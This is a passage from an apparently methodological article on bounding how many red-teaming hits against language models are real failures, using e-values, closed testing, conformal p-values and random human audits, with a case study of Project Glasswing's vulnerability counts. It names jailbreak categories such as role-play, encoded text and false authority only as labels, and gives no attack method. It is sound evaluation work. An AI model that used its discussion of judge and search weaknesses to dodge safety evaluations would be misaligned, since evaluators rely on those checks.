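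E-values are often weaker evidence than the best p-value from the same data. For example, eight failures in 20 give a p-value of about 1/2,400 but an e-value of only 322. Hartog and Lei (2026), in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*, prove that averaging e-values confirms at least as many individual hypotheses as converting them to p-values and using Bonferroni tests. But they add that when the sample size is fixed and good p-values are available, the gain from averaging generally does not make up for the weaker evidence on each hypothesis. For re-runs with separate seeds and environments, the Simes test is usually better. Averaging e-values is more useful when the team can't remove the dependence between hits or wants to keep adding evidence over time.

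### Trimming the list before the test

The hits with no evidence behind them weakened the bounds in the table. As with the Simes test, a team can limit this effect by shortening the list before it sees the test data, for example by dropping hits with low judge scores.

The team can also use some re-runs for a pilot. Suppose the list of 100 contains six prompts that fail half the time and 94 that fail 2% of the time. The team runs each prompt five times, drops every prompt that doesn't fail, and discards the pilot results. Each of the six strong prompts has a 97% chance of staying on the list, and about nine of the 94 others stay too. If all six remain with nine others, and new re-runs give the six an e-value of 200 each, the hardest group has a mean of 200/10 = 20, which is just enough to confirm all six. Without the pilot, the same e-values would confirm none. The bound still holds for the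 original list, because any real failures among the dropped hits could only add to the count.

If the team instead removed the 94 zeros after seeing them, the guarantee would no longer hold. In a list of only false alarms, a few may have high e-values by luck, and removing the rest would leave only those.

More re-runs can also make up for a longer list, and you may need fewer than you would expect from the table. With the bet used above, each re-run of a prompt that fails half the time multiplies its e-value by a geometric mean of about 1.5, so five or six extra re-runs are typically enough to raise the e-value from 200 to 2,000. For a prompt that fails 30% of the time, it takes about 15.

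Hartog and Lei also allow weighted averages, which remain valid under any dependence if the team fixes the weights beforehand. Giving more weight to hits with high judge scores is less drastic than dropping those with low scores.

### One fault or 500?

A valid count of failing prompts can still be a poor guide to how many separate faults a model has. If a model fails half the time on each of 500 paraphrases of one attack, fresh re-runs can correctly certify that nearly all 500 prompts fail too often, but a developer might fix them all with one change. A model with five unrelated faults, each found through a single prompt, would have a count of only five.

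To get a count closer to the number of faults, a team can sort the hits into groups of near-duplicates and give each group one null hypothesis, that no hit in the group is real. This is the group's intersection hypothesis, so the same tests apply. Suppose ten hits fall into four groups. A group's Simes p-value is the lowest significance level at which the Simes test would reject that group's null hypothesis.

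| Group | P-values of its hits | Simes p-value of the group |
|---|---|---|
| A: role-play | 0.001 for each of six paraphrases | 0.001 |
| B: encoded text | 0.012, 0.4 | 0.024 |
| C: invented emergency | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| D: false authority | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Closed testing on the ten separate hits certifies at least seven real failures, six in group A and one in group B. Closed testing on the four group p-values certifies that at least three groups (A, B and C) contain a real failure. Six of the seven failures are versions of one attack, so the number of groups is a better measure of how many problems the model has.

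Group C appears only in the second analysis. Its p-value of 0.02 is too high among ten hits, because the test can't reject it together with the p-values 0.4 and 0.5, but it is low enough among four groups. Merging near-duplicates shortens the list, which helps the remaining entries in the same way as trimming.

The team must choose these groups before the re-runs. To group the hits afterwards, it can use the bounds from the first analysis and count the groups for which d is at least 1. Here that gives two groups, A and B. This method is valid for any grouping because the bounds hold for all sets simultaneously. If the team reports both analyses, each has 95% confidence, but the confidence that both are correct is only guaranteed to be at least 90% unless the team splits the error allowance between them.

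Using the Simes test within groups and then across them is valid if the p-values of the false alarms are independent or have positive regression dependence. Chi and colleagues report that this holds even when the groups overlap. Under arbitrary dependence, a team can average the e-values within each group and then across groups. Vovk and Wang mention that their approach could also bound the number of groups with real findings, but they don't develop this.

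Testing groups can also save many re-runs. Testing 500 paraphrases separately, at 20 re-runs each, takes 10,000 outputs. To test whether any of them is real, a team can pick 20 paraphrases in advance and run each once. If no paraphrase fails more than 5% of the time, seven or more failures are no more likely than in 20 runs of a single prompt that fails 5% of the time. Seven failures would therefore have a p-value of at most 0.000034, as before. The result would show that at least one of the paraphrases fails too often, but not which one.

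The number of groups is still not exactly the number of faults. If the groups are too narrow, the same fault appears in several of them. A group that is too broad may contain several faults but count only once, because its null hypothesis is false if even one of its hits is real. The statistical guarantee holds for whatever groups the team draws, but judging whether they match the model's faults requires knowledge of the attacks.

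## What if the flagged prompts are not exchangeable with anything?

Fresh re-runs don't require exchangeability, but they can take tens of thousands of new outputs, and some incidents can't be replayed. It takes less work to use scores that a judge has already given. The team collects a reference set of n outputs that people have confirmed to be false alarms and ranks each hit's score among theirs. A hit that outscores nearly all of them is unlikely to be a false alarm, provided that the false alarms among the hits score like those in the reference set, which is often not the case in red-teaming.

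### Ranking a hit among known false alarms

The comparison gives each hit a conformal p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of reference scores at least as high}}{n+1}.$$

Suppose the hit is a false alarm and is exchangeable with the n reference outputs. Its score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores, so the probability that it is among the top k is k/(n + 1). This makes the p-value valid even if the judge is inaccurate, as long as the judge's errors affect the hit and the reference outputs in the same way.

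With n known false alarms in the reference set, a hit's p-value can't fall below 1/(n + 1). If n = 199, a hit that outscores the whole reference set has a p-value of 1/200 = 0.005. Confirming a single hit among 1,000 at the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00005 would take at least 19,999 known false alarms.

Testing hits in groups helps here. Suppose 300 of 1,000 hits outscore all 199 reference outputs, and the other 700 have p-values above 0.05. The Simes test rejects the 700 combined with 78 of the 300, but not with 77, so h is 777 and closed testing certifies that at least 223 of the 300 are real failures. Any group of 77 chosen from the 300 gets a bound of zero, however high their scores. If fewer than 100 of the 1,000 hits had p-values of 0.05 or less, every bound would be zero.

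### Closed testing with conformal p-values

*Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (Magnani, Sesia and Solari, 2026) combines these p-values with closed testing in a method called ACODE. The method is used to count outliers, meaning data points that do not come from the same distribution as a reference set of inliers. In an evaluation, the false alarms would be the inliers and the real failures would be the outliers.

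The method trains a classifier to score how unusual each data point is, then scores the reference set and the test data. It converts the scores to conformal p-values and runs closed testing on them. This gives a lower bound d(S) on the number of outliers in every subset S of the test data, with the usual simultaneous guarantee. A team with a judge could skip the training and use the judge's scores.

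One of the local tests is the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which counts how often a test score exceeds a reference score across all pairs. This is equivalent to rejecting a group when the average of its conformal p-values is low enough, so the test can detect outliers even when no single p-value is low. In an example from Magnani and colleagues, there are seven reference scores and five test scores. Four of the five exceed every reference score, but their p-values are still 1/8 = 0.125, so the Simes test can't reject any group at the 5% level. Closed testing with the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test shows that at least two of the five are outliers, and that at least one of the top three is.

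The best local test depends on the data, but a team that tries several and keeps the highest bound loses its guarantee. ACODE avoids this by setting aside a second batch of known inliers. It mixes the main reference set into the test data without labels and uses the second batch as the reference for a trial run. It chooses the classifier and local test that give the highest bound on this mixture, then separates the main reference set from the test data for the final analysis. The inliers remain exchangeable because the choice treats the reference and test data alike.

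The researchers tried the method on simulated particle collisions, with a reference set of 1,000 known background events and test sets of 10,000 events. The table shows the median lower bounds at 90% confidence.

| True outliers | Simes | Fisher, corrected | Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney | Chosen by ACODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 0 | 65 | 50 | 68 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 579 | 620 | 624 |
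| 1,500 | 272 | 994 | 1,096 | 1,094 |

When there were no outliers, ACODE wrongly reported some in 5% of runs, compared with 47% for picking the best-looking result without the extra step. The Simes test does poorly here because the outliers are numerous but hard to tell apart from the background. In other simulations, the Simes test gave the highest bounds for very small groups of top-scoring points.

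These results show how much the method can certify when its exchangeability assumption holds. It held here because the inliers in the reference and test sets were random draws from the same data.

### Sharing one reference set

All the p-values are computed from the same reference set, so they are dependent. If the 199 reference outputs happen to have unusually low scores, every hit looks more suspicious than it should.

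This dependence does not invalidate the Simes test. A low p-value for one false alarm suggests that the reference scores are low, which makes low p-values for the other false alarms more likely. Bates and colleagues proved in 2023 that conformal p-values have this property, called positive regression dependence.

Fisher's test needs a correction because, with 199 reference outputs, the ordinary version would wrongly reject a group of 1,000 false alarms about 17% of the time. Bates and colleagues derived a stricter limit that is valid when the group and the reference set are both large.

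Exchangeability also determines exactly how the p-values depend on each other, because it makes every ordering of the false alarms' scores equally likely. A team can therefore calculate or simulate the right rejection limit for a test instead of allowing for the worst possible dependence. With 100 hits and 100 reference outputs, the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test at the 10% level rejects if the average p-value is at most 0.453. A test of the average that allowed for any dependence would reject only if it were at most 0.05. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) uses the same known distribution to bound the share of false findings at every p-value cut-off at once.

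### How red-teaming breaks the comparison

A low conformal p-value is evidence that a hit differs from the reference false alarms. The hit may be a real failure or a false alarm of a kind that tends to score higher.

Flagging alone creates such a difference if the reference set consists of ordinary harmless outputs, because most of those score below the judge's threshold. The team can correct this by keeping only reference outputs that pass the threshold.

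Differences in style are harder to correct. *A Coin Flip for Safety* noted that attacks can distort a model's text. If the judge gives high scores to harmless but garbled text, false alarms from such an attack will score higher than those from plain requests. Outputs from an older model can also be a poor reference for a newer one, because the judge may score their styles differently.

The search itself can also raise the scores. *Value Probes*, which keeps the highest judge score among 96 replies in each audit, compared its search with Petri at an equal token budget. Its average peak score was 15 to 24 points higher on a 100-point scale, even when the search chose at random which branches to continue. Guiding the search with predicted judge scores raised it further. Some of the increase may come from judge errors.

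To see how this can inflate a count, suppose a list has 1,000 hits, all of them false alarms. For each prompt, the search found k flagged outputs and kept the one with the highest score. The reference set contains 199 false alarms from prompts where the search stopped at the first flagged output. If the scores are otherwise independent and identically distributed, closed testing at 95% confidence typically gives these bounds for the whole list:

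| Flagged outputs per prompt (k) | Simes | Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | about 350 |
| 10 | 0 | about 980 |
| 96 | about 900 | more than 990 |

The correct number is zero in every row. With k = 2, the average p-value is about 1/3, well below the limit of 0.466 for a group of 1,000, so the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test certifies about 350 real failures when there are none. Lehmann proved in 1953 that this is the most powerful rank test for detecting a small share of scores that are each the higher of two reference draws. A search that keeps the better of two tries produces exactly that pattern. The Simes test is more robust because it needs many hits at the very top of the ranking, but it also fails when the search is long enough.

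Near-copies of a prompt can break exchangeability even if the search keeps the first flagged output. If the 1,000 false alarms are paraphrases of one prompt and all receive the same score, the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test rejects whenever that score is in roughly the top 47% of the reference distribution, while the Simes test rejects only when it is in about the top 5%.

### A reference set from the same list

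The most dependable remedy is to take the reference set from the flagged list itself. People label a random sample of the hits, and the false alarms in that sample become the reference set. The hits outside the sample form the test data. Because the sample is random, the labelled and unlabelled false alarms are exchangeable, regardless of how the search produced them or how many are near-copies.

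This method works even if the false alarms in one category score much higher than the rest. Closed testing needs a valid test only for the set of all false alarms among the unlabelled hits, and the labelled false alarms make that test possible because they are a random sample from the same pool. The team can still choose a category after seeing the results, and it can add any real failures found during labelling to its lower bound.

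The number of labels needed depends on the judge's precision. Finding 199 false alarms takes about 255 labels at 22% precision and about 3,300 at 94%, which may be more hits than the list contains. Reusing labels from another evaluation takes less work but brings back the exchangeability problem. The 5,205 false alarms in *A Coin Flip for Safety* would lower the minimum p-value to about 0.0002, but they reflect that study's mix of attacks, models and requests.

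A valid comparison may still certify very few real failures. For example, JailJudge's scores barely separated harmful outputs from harmless ones on Llama-3.1-8B, so few real failures would stand out from the reference set. The team can rank with a different judge, but a random audit can give a bound from the same labels without any scores. The comparison is worth adding only if the scores separate real failures from false alarms reasonably well.

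Magnani and colleagues assume a reference set that contains only inliers, and leave contamination to future work. If people mistake some high-scoring real failures for false alarms, the p-values rise and the bound will usually be too low rather than too high.

### Reweighting a known shift

If the reference set has the wrong mix of outputs, the team can give more weight to the kinds it contains too few of. Let w be the ratio between how common a kind of output is among the false alarms on the list and how common it is in the population that supplied the reference set. *ConfHit* (2026) gives the weighted p-value for a known ratio. In the version where high scores are suspicious, it is

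$$p_w = \frac{w_{\text{hit}} + \text{total weight of reference outputs scoring at least as high}}{w_{\text{hit}} + \text{total weight of all reference outputs}}.$$

Suppose encoded-text attacks supply 10% of the reference population but 50% of the false alarms on the list. Their outputs then have a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and outputs from plain requests have a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The reference set contains 19 encoded-text outputs and 180 plain ones. A hit from an encoded-text attack scores below five of the 19 and above everything else. Its ordinary p-value is 6/200 = 0.03, but its weighted p-value is

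$$\frac{5 + 5\times 5}{5 + 19\times 5 + 180\times 0.5/0.9} = \frac{30}{200} = 0.15.$$

The adjustment also raises the lowest possible p-value for such a hit from 0.005 to 0.025, because there are few reference outputs of its kind.

The main difficulty is finding the weights, because a team knows how many hits came from each attack but not how many of those hits are false alarms. Every kind of output on the list must also occur in the reference population, which *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) calls the support condition. A new attack without any known false alarms does not meet this condition.

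Even correct weights adjust only for features the team can observe. The standard method assumes that outputs with the same features have the same distribution of scores in both sets. A search that keeps the highest score changes that distribution directly, so weighting by attack type would not correct for this.

Reweighting can also remove the positive regression dependence that justifies the Simes test. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, constructed a case in which the weighted p-values lack this property. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controlled the FDR in all their simulations, and *Almost Controlled* (2026) analyses how far the FDR could exceed its target, but neither result is about simultaneous bounds.

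Bonferroni tests allow any dependence, but with a minimum p-value near 0.005 they would certify no failures on a list of 1,000. A team could instead build valid e-values from a weighted reference set, as *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) shows, and average them within each group, whatever their dependence.

### How much bias would reduce the bound to zero?

A team that can't measure the shift can ask how large it would have to be to overturn the team's result. This is a sensitivity analysis, and *Simultaneous Inference for False Discovery Proportions under Sensitivity Models for Observational Studies* (Lin and Fogarty, 2025) combines it with closed testing.

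In an observational study, researchers compare people who had some exposure with people who did not, without having assigned the exposure at random. They can match people on recorded characteristics, but matched people may still differ in unrecorded ways. Lin and Fogarty model their data with a number Γ that limits this hidden bias. With Γ = 2, one person's odds of exposure can be at most twice those of another person in the same matched group. For each Γ, the method reports the worst bound over all patterns of bias within the limit. If the true bias is within the limit, the bounds hold for all sets of outcomes simultaneously.

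Lin and Fogarty applied this to 21 possible effects of childhood abuse, using data on 3,469 people who had left high school in 1957. For a group of four outcomes, including alcohol use and closeness to a spouse, they could conclude that abuse affected at least two for any Γ below 1.46. The limit would have been 1.42 if they had assumed a separate worst case for each outcome, instead of requiring a single pattern of bias to explain all the outcomes together. They also prove that it takes at least as much bias to overturn the claim that at least one outcome in a group is affected as to overturn the claim that a particular outcome in the group is affected.

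Extending this idea to judge scores is a proposal, not an established method. Suppose a false alarm found by the search is at most Γ times as likely as a reference false alarm to exceed any given score. A false alarm's p-value is then at or below any level u with probability at most Γu, so multiplying the p-value by Γ makes it valid again.

The Simes test remains valid for these adjusted p-values if the false alarms' scores are independent of one another and of the reference set. In the worst case, every false alarm on the list comes from the top 1/Γ of the reference distribution, and the p-values still have positive regression dependence.

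In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 hits outscored all 199 reference outputs, and closed testing certified that at least 223 of them were real failures. The bound falls to 177 at Γ = 1.5, 126 at Γ = 2, and 1 at Γ = 3, and it is zero for any larger Γ. The team could report that its finding of at least one real failure holds unless the search more than tripled a false alarm's chance of a high score.

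The way the search works can suggest a value for Γ. If the search keeps the highest of k scores, each with the same distribution as a reference score, Γ is at most k, even if the k scores are dependent. In this example, keeping the higher of two scores would leave a bound of 126. If the search kept the highest of 96, the team would have to multiply the minimum p-value of 0.005 by 96, giving 0.48, and could certify nothing. It would need at least 1,919 reference outputs for any adjusted p-value to be as low as 0.05.

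No value of Γ is large enough if the list contains a kind of false alarm that the reference set lacks and that always gets top scores. Harmless safety advice that a judge always mistakes for dangerous instructions could be one example. Neither the scores nor the size of the reference set would show the problem, but people could find it by reading a sample of hits from the list.

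## Can checking a random sample of the hits certify the count?

Checking a random sample of the hits can certify the count, and it requires fewer assumptions than using re-runs or known false alarms. A team draws flagged hits at random and has people read them. The number of false alarms they find limits how many the whole list can contain. The team doesn't need to know how the search worked or how the hits depend on one another, but it needs a random draw and reviewers whose verdicts it can treat as correct.

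### Randomness from the draw

The team first freezes its list of m flagged hits. Each hit is either a real failure or a false alarm, and these labels are fixed but not yet known. The team then draws n hits at random, with every set of n equally likely. This draw is the only source of randomness in the calculation, and the team controls it.

If k of the m hits are false alarms, the number X that end up in the sample has a hypergeometric distribution, the one that describes dealing cards from a shuffled pack. Bartroff, Lorden and Wang (2021), in *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes*, give its formula, which in the notation used here is

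$$P_k(X=x)=\binom{k}{x}\binom{m-k}{n-x}\Big/\binom{m}{n}.$$

The formula does not depend on the prompts. Suppose half of a list of 1,000 hits are paraphrases of one attack, and these are either all real or all false alarms. Their labels are highly dependent, but a random draw of 200 hits will still contain about 100 paraphrases, and the formula gives the exact probability of each possible number. A search that favoured high judge scores would change which hits are on the list, but it would not affect the random draw, which happens afterwards.

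The audit can count recorded outputs that break the rule, but not prompts that fail more than 10% of the time.

### Election audits

Election officials use the same reasoning to check machine counts of votes. Since 1965, California has required a hand count in a random 1% of each county's voting precincts. *Conservative statistical post-election audits* (Stark, 2008) pointed out that no fixed percentage short of 100% gives high confidence in every contest, because the number of precincts needed depends on the margin of victory and the errors found. Officials could use earlier methods to calculate how many precincts they had to check to find at least one error if the outcome was wrong. But hand counts routinely find small errors, and those methods included no rule for what to do next.

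Stark's null hypothesis is that the announced outcome is wrong. Officials count more precincts by hand until they can reject that hypothesis or have counted every ballot. If the outcome is wrong, there is at least a 1 − α chance that they will count every ballot, so *RiLACS* (2021) and other work call this a risk-limiting audit. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes the first four such audits that officials used to confirm live results.

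A rule such as "review 5% of the flags" has the same weakness as California's 1% rule. However, a team auditing flagged hits can stop after one sample and report whatever lower bound the sample supports, without having to continue to a full count.

*GateAudit* (Panda, December 2026) applies risk-limiting audits to AI agents to find which of several agents passes the most tasks in a fixed set without running every agent on every task. It runs a random selection and names a winner, with at most a 5% chance of naming the wrong one. This limit holds even if the preliminary results that guide the selection rank the agents in the wrong order, because the probability comes from the auditor's random draw. The method certifies a winner and doesn't count failures, but one component comes close to checking a count. The method treats some preliminary results as final, and an optional random check of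 150 of them detects a 2% error rate 94% of the time.

### A bound for the whole list

Suppose the reviewers find F false alarms in their sample. A total of k false alarms on the list is plausible if it would give F or fewer in the sample with probability above α. The largest plausible total is

$$k^*=\max\{k : P_k(X\le F)>\alpha\},$$

and the list contains at least m − k* real failures with confidence 1 − α. For this to be wrong, the sample must contain so few false alarms that a count that low had a probability of at most α.

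For example, reviewers read five hits from a list of ten and find four real failures and one false alarm. If the list had five false alarms, the chance of seeing at most one would be 26/252, or 10.3%. With six false alarms, it would be 6/252, or 2.4%. At α = 5%, k* is therefore 5, and at least five of the ten hits are real. The reviewers have found four of these, so at least one of the five unread hits must also be real.

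The table shows the bound for a list of 1,000 hits at 95% confidence. The last column uses the precision that *A Coin Flip for Safety* found.

| Hits read | Certified if 70% of them are real | Certified if 22% of them are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 620 | about 157 |
| 200 | 649 | 178 |
| 400 | 669 | 194 |

Extrapolating from the sample to all the hits would give estimates of 700 and 220 real failures. Checking just 100 hits is enough to certify most of each estimate, and checking 400 instead raises the certified count by fewer than 50.

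### A bound for every subset

Closed testing extends this to every subset S. The local test rejects a group K if the reviewers confirmed any of its members as real, or if improbably few of its members are in the sample. The second condition means that P_k(X ≤ x) is at most α, where k is the number of hits in K and x is the number of those in the sample. When every hit in K is a false alarm, the first condition can't hold and the second holds with probability at most α, so the test is valid.

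As before, each group that the test does not reject is a candidate for the full set of false alarms. The candidate that puts the most false alarms in S determines d(S). It can include all F false alarms that the reviewers found, because adding one raises both k and x by one, which never makes rejection more likely. Such a candidate can have up to k* members.

Let f be the number of audited false alarms outside S. They take up f of the k* places, leaving at most k* − f for hits in S. The candidate also can't include any of the c(S) hits in S that the reviewers confirmed. Therefore

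$$d(S)=\max\big(c(S),\ |S|-k^*+f\big).$$

All these bounds hold simultaneously, by the usual proof for closed testing. In the example with ten hits, let S be the five unread ones. None of them is confirmed and the one audited false alarm is outside S, so d(S) = 5 − 5 + 1 = 1.

The term f helps a team whose judge is good at ranking. Suppose reviewers read 200 of 1,000 hits and find 60 false alarms, so k* = 351. The team then decides to report the 700 hits with the highest judge scores. If 50 of the 60 false alarms are outside this group, the bound for the group is 700 − 351 + 50 = 399, compared with 349 if none were outside it.

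### Counting software flaws in Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses its Claude models to find security flaws in important software. Its hits are reported flaws in other people's code rather than failures of an AI, but the counting problem is the same. According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview had reported 6,202 flaws in open-source software that it rated high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of them, finding 1,587 valid and confirming 1,094 as high or critical.

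If the 1,752 findings had been a uniform random draw, the 165 invalid ones would give k* = 648, and Anthropic could certify at least 5,554 valid flaws with 95% confidence. For severe flaws, the null hypothesis for each finding is that its severity isn't high or critical. This is true of 658 findings in the sample, so k* would be 2,431, and Anthropic could certify that at least 3,771 of the 6,202 are severe. Both bounds would hold together with at least 90% confidence.

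Anthropic projected nearly 3,900 severe flaws among the findings, which is the confirmed share, 62.4%, of all 6,202. The lower bound of 3,771 is about 100 below that. With so many verdicts, sampling error is small, but the bound's validity depends heavily on whether the checked findings were drawn at random.

Anthropic doesn't describe choosing findings for review at random. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) says that it prioritises critical and high-severity flaws for reporting, but doesn't say how it orders findings for review. If the firms began with the findings that had the clearest evidence, the unread ones could be less likely to be valid. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) separates what labels establish by themselves from what random sampling adds. Without a random draw, the labels from May are compatible with any number of valid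 flaws from 1,587 to 6,037, so they certify only 1,587 valid flaws and 1,094 severe ones.

Anthropic could have certified more valid flaws from a much smaller random sample. If the firms had read a random 200 of the 6,202 and found 181 valid, Anthropic could have certified about 5,360.

By 2 November 2026, the dashboard listed 37,966 candidates of all severities. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, a true positive rate of 94.2%. If the reviewed candidates had been drawn at random, this result would certify about 35,600 valid findings across the full list. But as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, the rate covers only the 17% of findings that the firms reviewed and gives no information about the rest.

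The security company VulnCheck has questioned the rate itself. Its researcher Patrick Garrity noted in September that Anthropic's ledger, a public list of some of the findings, had more withdrawn entries (245) than fixed ones (202). In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 419 withdrawn entries, about 1,650 duplicates and 217 fixes. The low number of fixes is weak evidence against the findings, because real flaws can go unfixed for a long time. KIberblick also found that the 629 flaws the dashboard counts as patched include those whose maintainers never replied to the report.

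Withdrawals are more relevant, but not every withdrawn finding was false. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), an entry can also be withdrawn because it duplicated a known issue or because editing its details created a new entry. Even if all 419 withdrawn entries had been false alarms among the 6,009 confirmed findings, the rate would still be about 88%.

The rate doesn't measure the number of separate flaws, because Anthropic counts a duplicate report of a real flaw as a true positive. If all 1,650 duplicates had been among the confirmed findings, the share of reviewed findings that were both valid and distinct could be as low as 62%. A team that wants to count separate flaws has to merge duplicates before it draws the sample, or have reviewers count a hit as real only if it is the first report of its flaw on the frozen list.

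The severity figures depend on who gives the rating. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. These findings aren't a random sample either, so the gap may differ on the full list. Even with a perfectly random sample, a bound that uses the security firms' ratings would not certify how many flaws the maintainers would call severe.

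### Why small groups get so little

One project can do much worse than the average. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes 45 reports that Anthropic sent to Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl. Of the 34 that curl had published, it had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine. This doesn't contradict the rate of 94.2%, since Anthropic sends some reports to maintainers without outside review, and maintainers may apply a different standard.

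The bound allows for this. With the November figures and a random draw, k* would be about 2,360, which is large enough for all 45 curl reports to be false alarms. The bound for curl would then be only the number of its reports that reviewers had confirmed.

The same thing happens in the earlier example with 1,000 hits in 20 categories of 50. Suppose the team reads 200 hits at random, including ten from each category, and seven of every ten are real. It can certify 649 real failures on the whole list, but in the self-preservation category it can certify only the seven that reviewers confirmed. Most of the 351 possible false alarms could be in any category, and 43 are enough to account for every other hit in that one.

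### Stratifying the audit

A team that knows which groups it cares about can divide the list into strata before the draw and take a random sample from each. It also divides α among them, so that the chance of an error in any stratum is still at most α in total. Stratum j then has its own k*ⱼ, and the bound for any set S is the sum of the bounds for its parts:

$$d(S)=\sum_j \max\big(c(S_j),\ |S_j|-k_j^*+f_j\big),$$

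where Sⱼ is the part of S in stratum j, and fⱼ is the number of audited false alarms in that stratum but outside S. *SemReuse* (2026), a method for reusing stored language-model results in database queries, uses exact bounds of this kind and also divides the error allowance before sampling.

With 20 categories, each gets an allowance of 0.25%. Three false alarms in a sample of ten give k*ⱼ = 36, so the team can certify 14 of the 50 self-preservation hits instead of seven. If all ten had been real, it could certify 30. But the bound for the whole list is weaker, since certifying 14 real failures in each of the 20 categories gives a total of only 280, compared with 649 from the unstratified bound.

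The team can avoid most of this loss by using one simple random sample for both purposes. Given the number of sampled hits in a category, those hits are a simple random sample of that category. The team can therefore split its 5% error allowance, using 2.5% for the whole list and dividing the other 2.5% among the categories. In the example, it can certify at least 639 real failures overall and at least 13 in each category, with 95% confidence that all 21 statements are true. It still has to define the categories before drawing the sample.

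Stratifying by judge score can help even more, because it needs fewer strata. When the team chose the 700 highest-scoring hits afterwards, the lower bound for that group was 399 real failures. If the team had made them a stratum in advance, with an allowance of 2.5%, the same 140 verdicts (130 real failures and ten false alarms) would have certified about 615. The false alarms among the other 300 hits would not have counted against this group.

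Reading every hit is simplest for very small groups. *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review* (2026), a framework for checking whether database records refer to the same person or thing, recommends this for its smallest strata. In a category with five or six hits, this takes only five or six verdicts and uses none of the error allowance, because there is no sampling.

How to divide the reading among larger strata depends on the claim. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, with strata defined by how confident the model said it was. With 200 labels, the typical error in its estimated accuracy was 4.6 percentage points when every stratum got the same number of labels and 2.5 points when larger strata got more. The strata were very uneven in size, so equal shares wasted labels on small ones. This comparison is the right one for an overall count,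 but for a claim about one rare but serious category, a team would want to read far more of that category than an allocation by size would give it.

### Reading the highest scores more often

Reviewers often start with the hits that the judge scored highest. If they check only those, the sample gives no information about the rest of the list, and the team can certify only the failures they have confirmed. A random sample can still favour high-scoring hits, as long as every hit has some chance of selection and the team records the probabilities.

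Suppose a list has 200 hits with high scores and 800 with lower ones. The team reads 100 from each group at random and confirms 90 of the high-scoring hits and 30 of the lower-scoring ones as real failures. Each high-scoring hit in the sample represents two hits on the list, and each lower-scoring one represents eight, so the correct estimate is 90 × 2 + 30 × 8 = 420 real failures. If the team ignored the groups, it would estimate 600, because 120 of the 200 hits it read were real failures. Computing a lower bound for each group at a 2.5% error rate and adding the two gives a lower bound of about 345 for the whole list.

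More flexible methods let the probability of selection vary from item to item. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes how an auditor can estimate what fraction of a company's money is misstated. An AI system's predictions of the errors can determine which transactions the auditor is more likely to examine. The guarantee comes only from the random draw, so it holds even if the predictions are useless. The method weights transactions by value, and a team could similarly weight failures by severity.

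The highest-scoring hits aren't necessarily the most informative to read. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requests human labels more often where the human verdict is hardest to predict, but gives every item a minimum probability of being selected. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, the method needed about 870 labels to reach a given precision, compared with 1,100 for the best alternative. Its theory assumes that items are independent draws from one population, which an adaptive search doesn't provide, whereas the financial method works on any fixed list. Both methods estimate a single overall figure, so a team that also wants bounds for subsets needs strata or a suitable local test for each group.

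Instead of reading hits from the list, reviewers could spend their time measuring the judge's error rates. Choi and colleagues compared these two uses of human labelling in 56 pairings of a model with a judge. Even under assumptions that favoured the judge, measuring its errors took fewer human labels in only six pairings, and in none on a harder benchmark with images. Judges that were right most of the time often accepted too many wrong answers for this approach to be useful. These results concern estimates of accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but they are a reason to try reading the hits first.

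### When reviewers make mistakes

Stark assumes that the truth is whatever the hand count shows, and explains that if the hand count differs from the machine count, officials usually repeat it until they are confident in it. The bound for flagged hits likewise depends on treating the reviewers' judgments as the truth. Mistaking a real failure for a false alarm can only make the bound lower than necessary, but confirming a false alarm can make it too high. Anthropic acknowledges that the firms reviewing its findings may make both kinds of mistake.

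A team can allow for up to e wrong confirmations by replacing F with F + e and subtracting e from the confirmed count c(S). If 2% of the 1,587 confirmations in the May figures were wrong, or about 32, then with a random draw k* would rise from 648 to 766 and the bound would fall from 5,554 to 5,436. Each wrong confirmation lowers the bound by between three and four hits, because the sample is a little over a quarter of the list. In a sample of 200 from that list, each verdict would represent 31 hits, so it would be worth checking each one more carefully.

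The team can estimate e with a second audit. More expert reviewers re-read a random sample of the confirmed hits, and the same hypergeometric formula gives an upper bound on the number of mistakes among the rest. If they re-read 300 of the 1,587 and agree with every confirmation, the team can be 99% confident that at most 21 are wrong. This leaves an error allowance of 4% for the main bound. The method works only if the second reviewers are reliable. If both groups see the judge's explanation before they decide, they may make the same mistake, so it's safer to hide it from them.

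Some hits in the sample may never get a verdict, for example because the logs are incomplete or the reviewers can't agree. The team should count these hits as false alarms, which lowers the bound but keeps it valid. Replacing them with other hits would skew the sample toward easy cases, which may be real more often. A clearer standard for confirming a hit will leave fewer hits without a verdict.

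## What can be guaranteed while the search for failures is still running?

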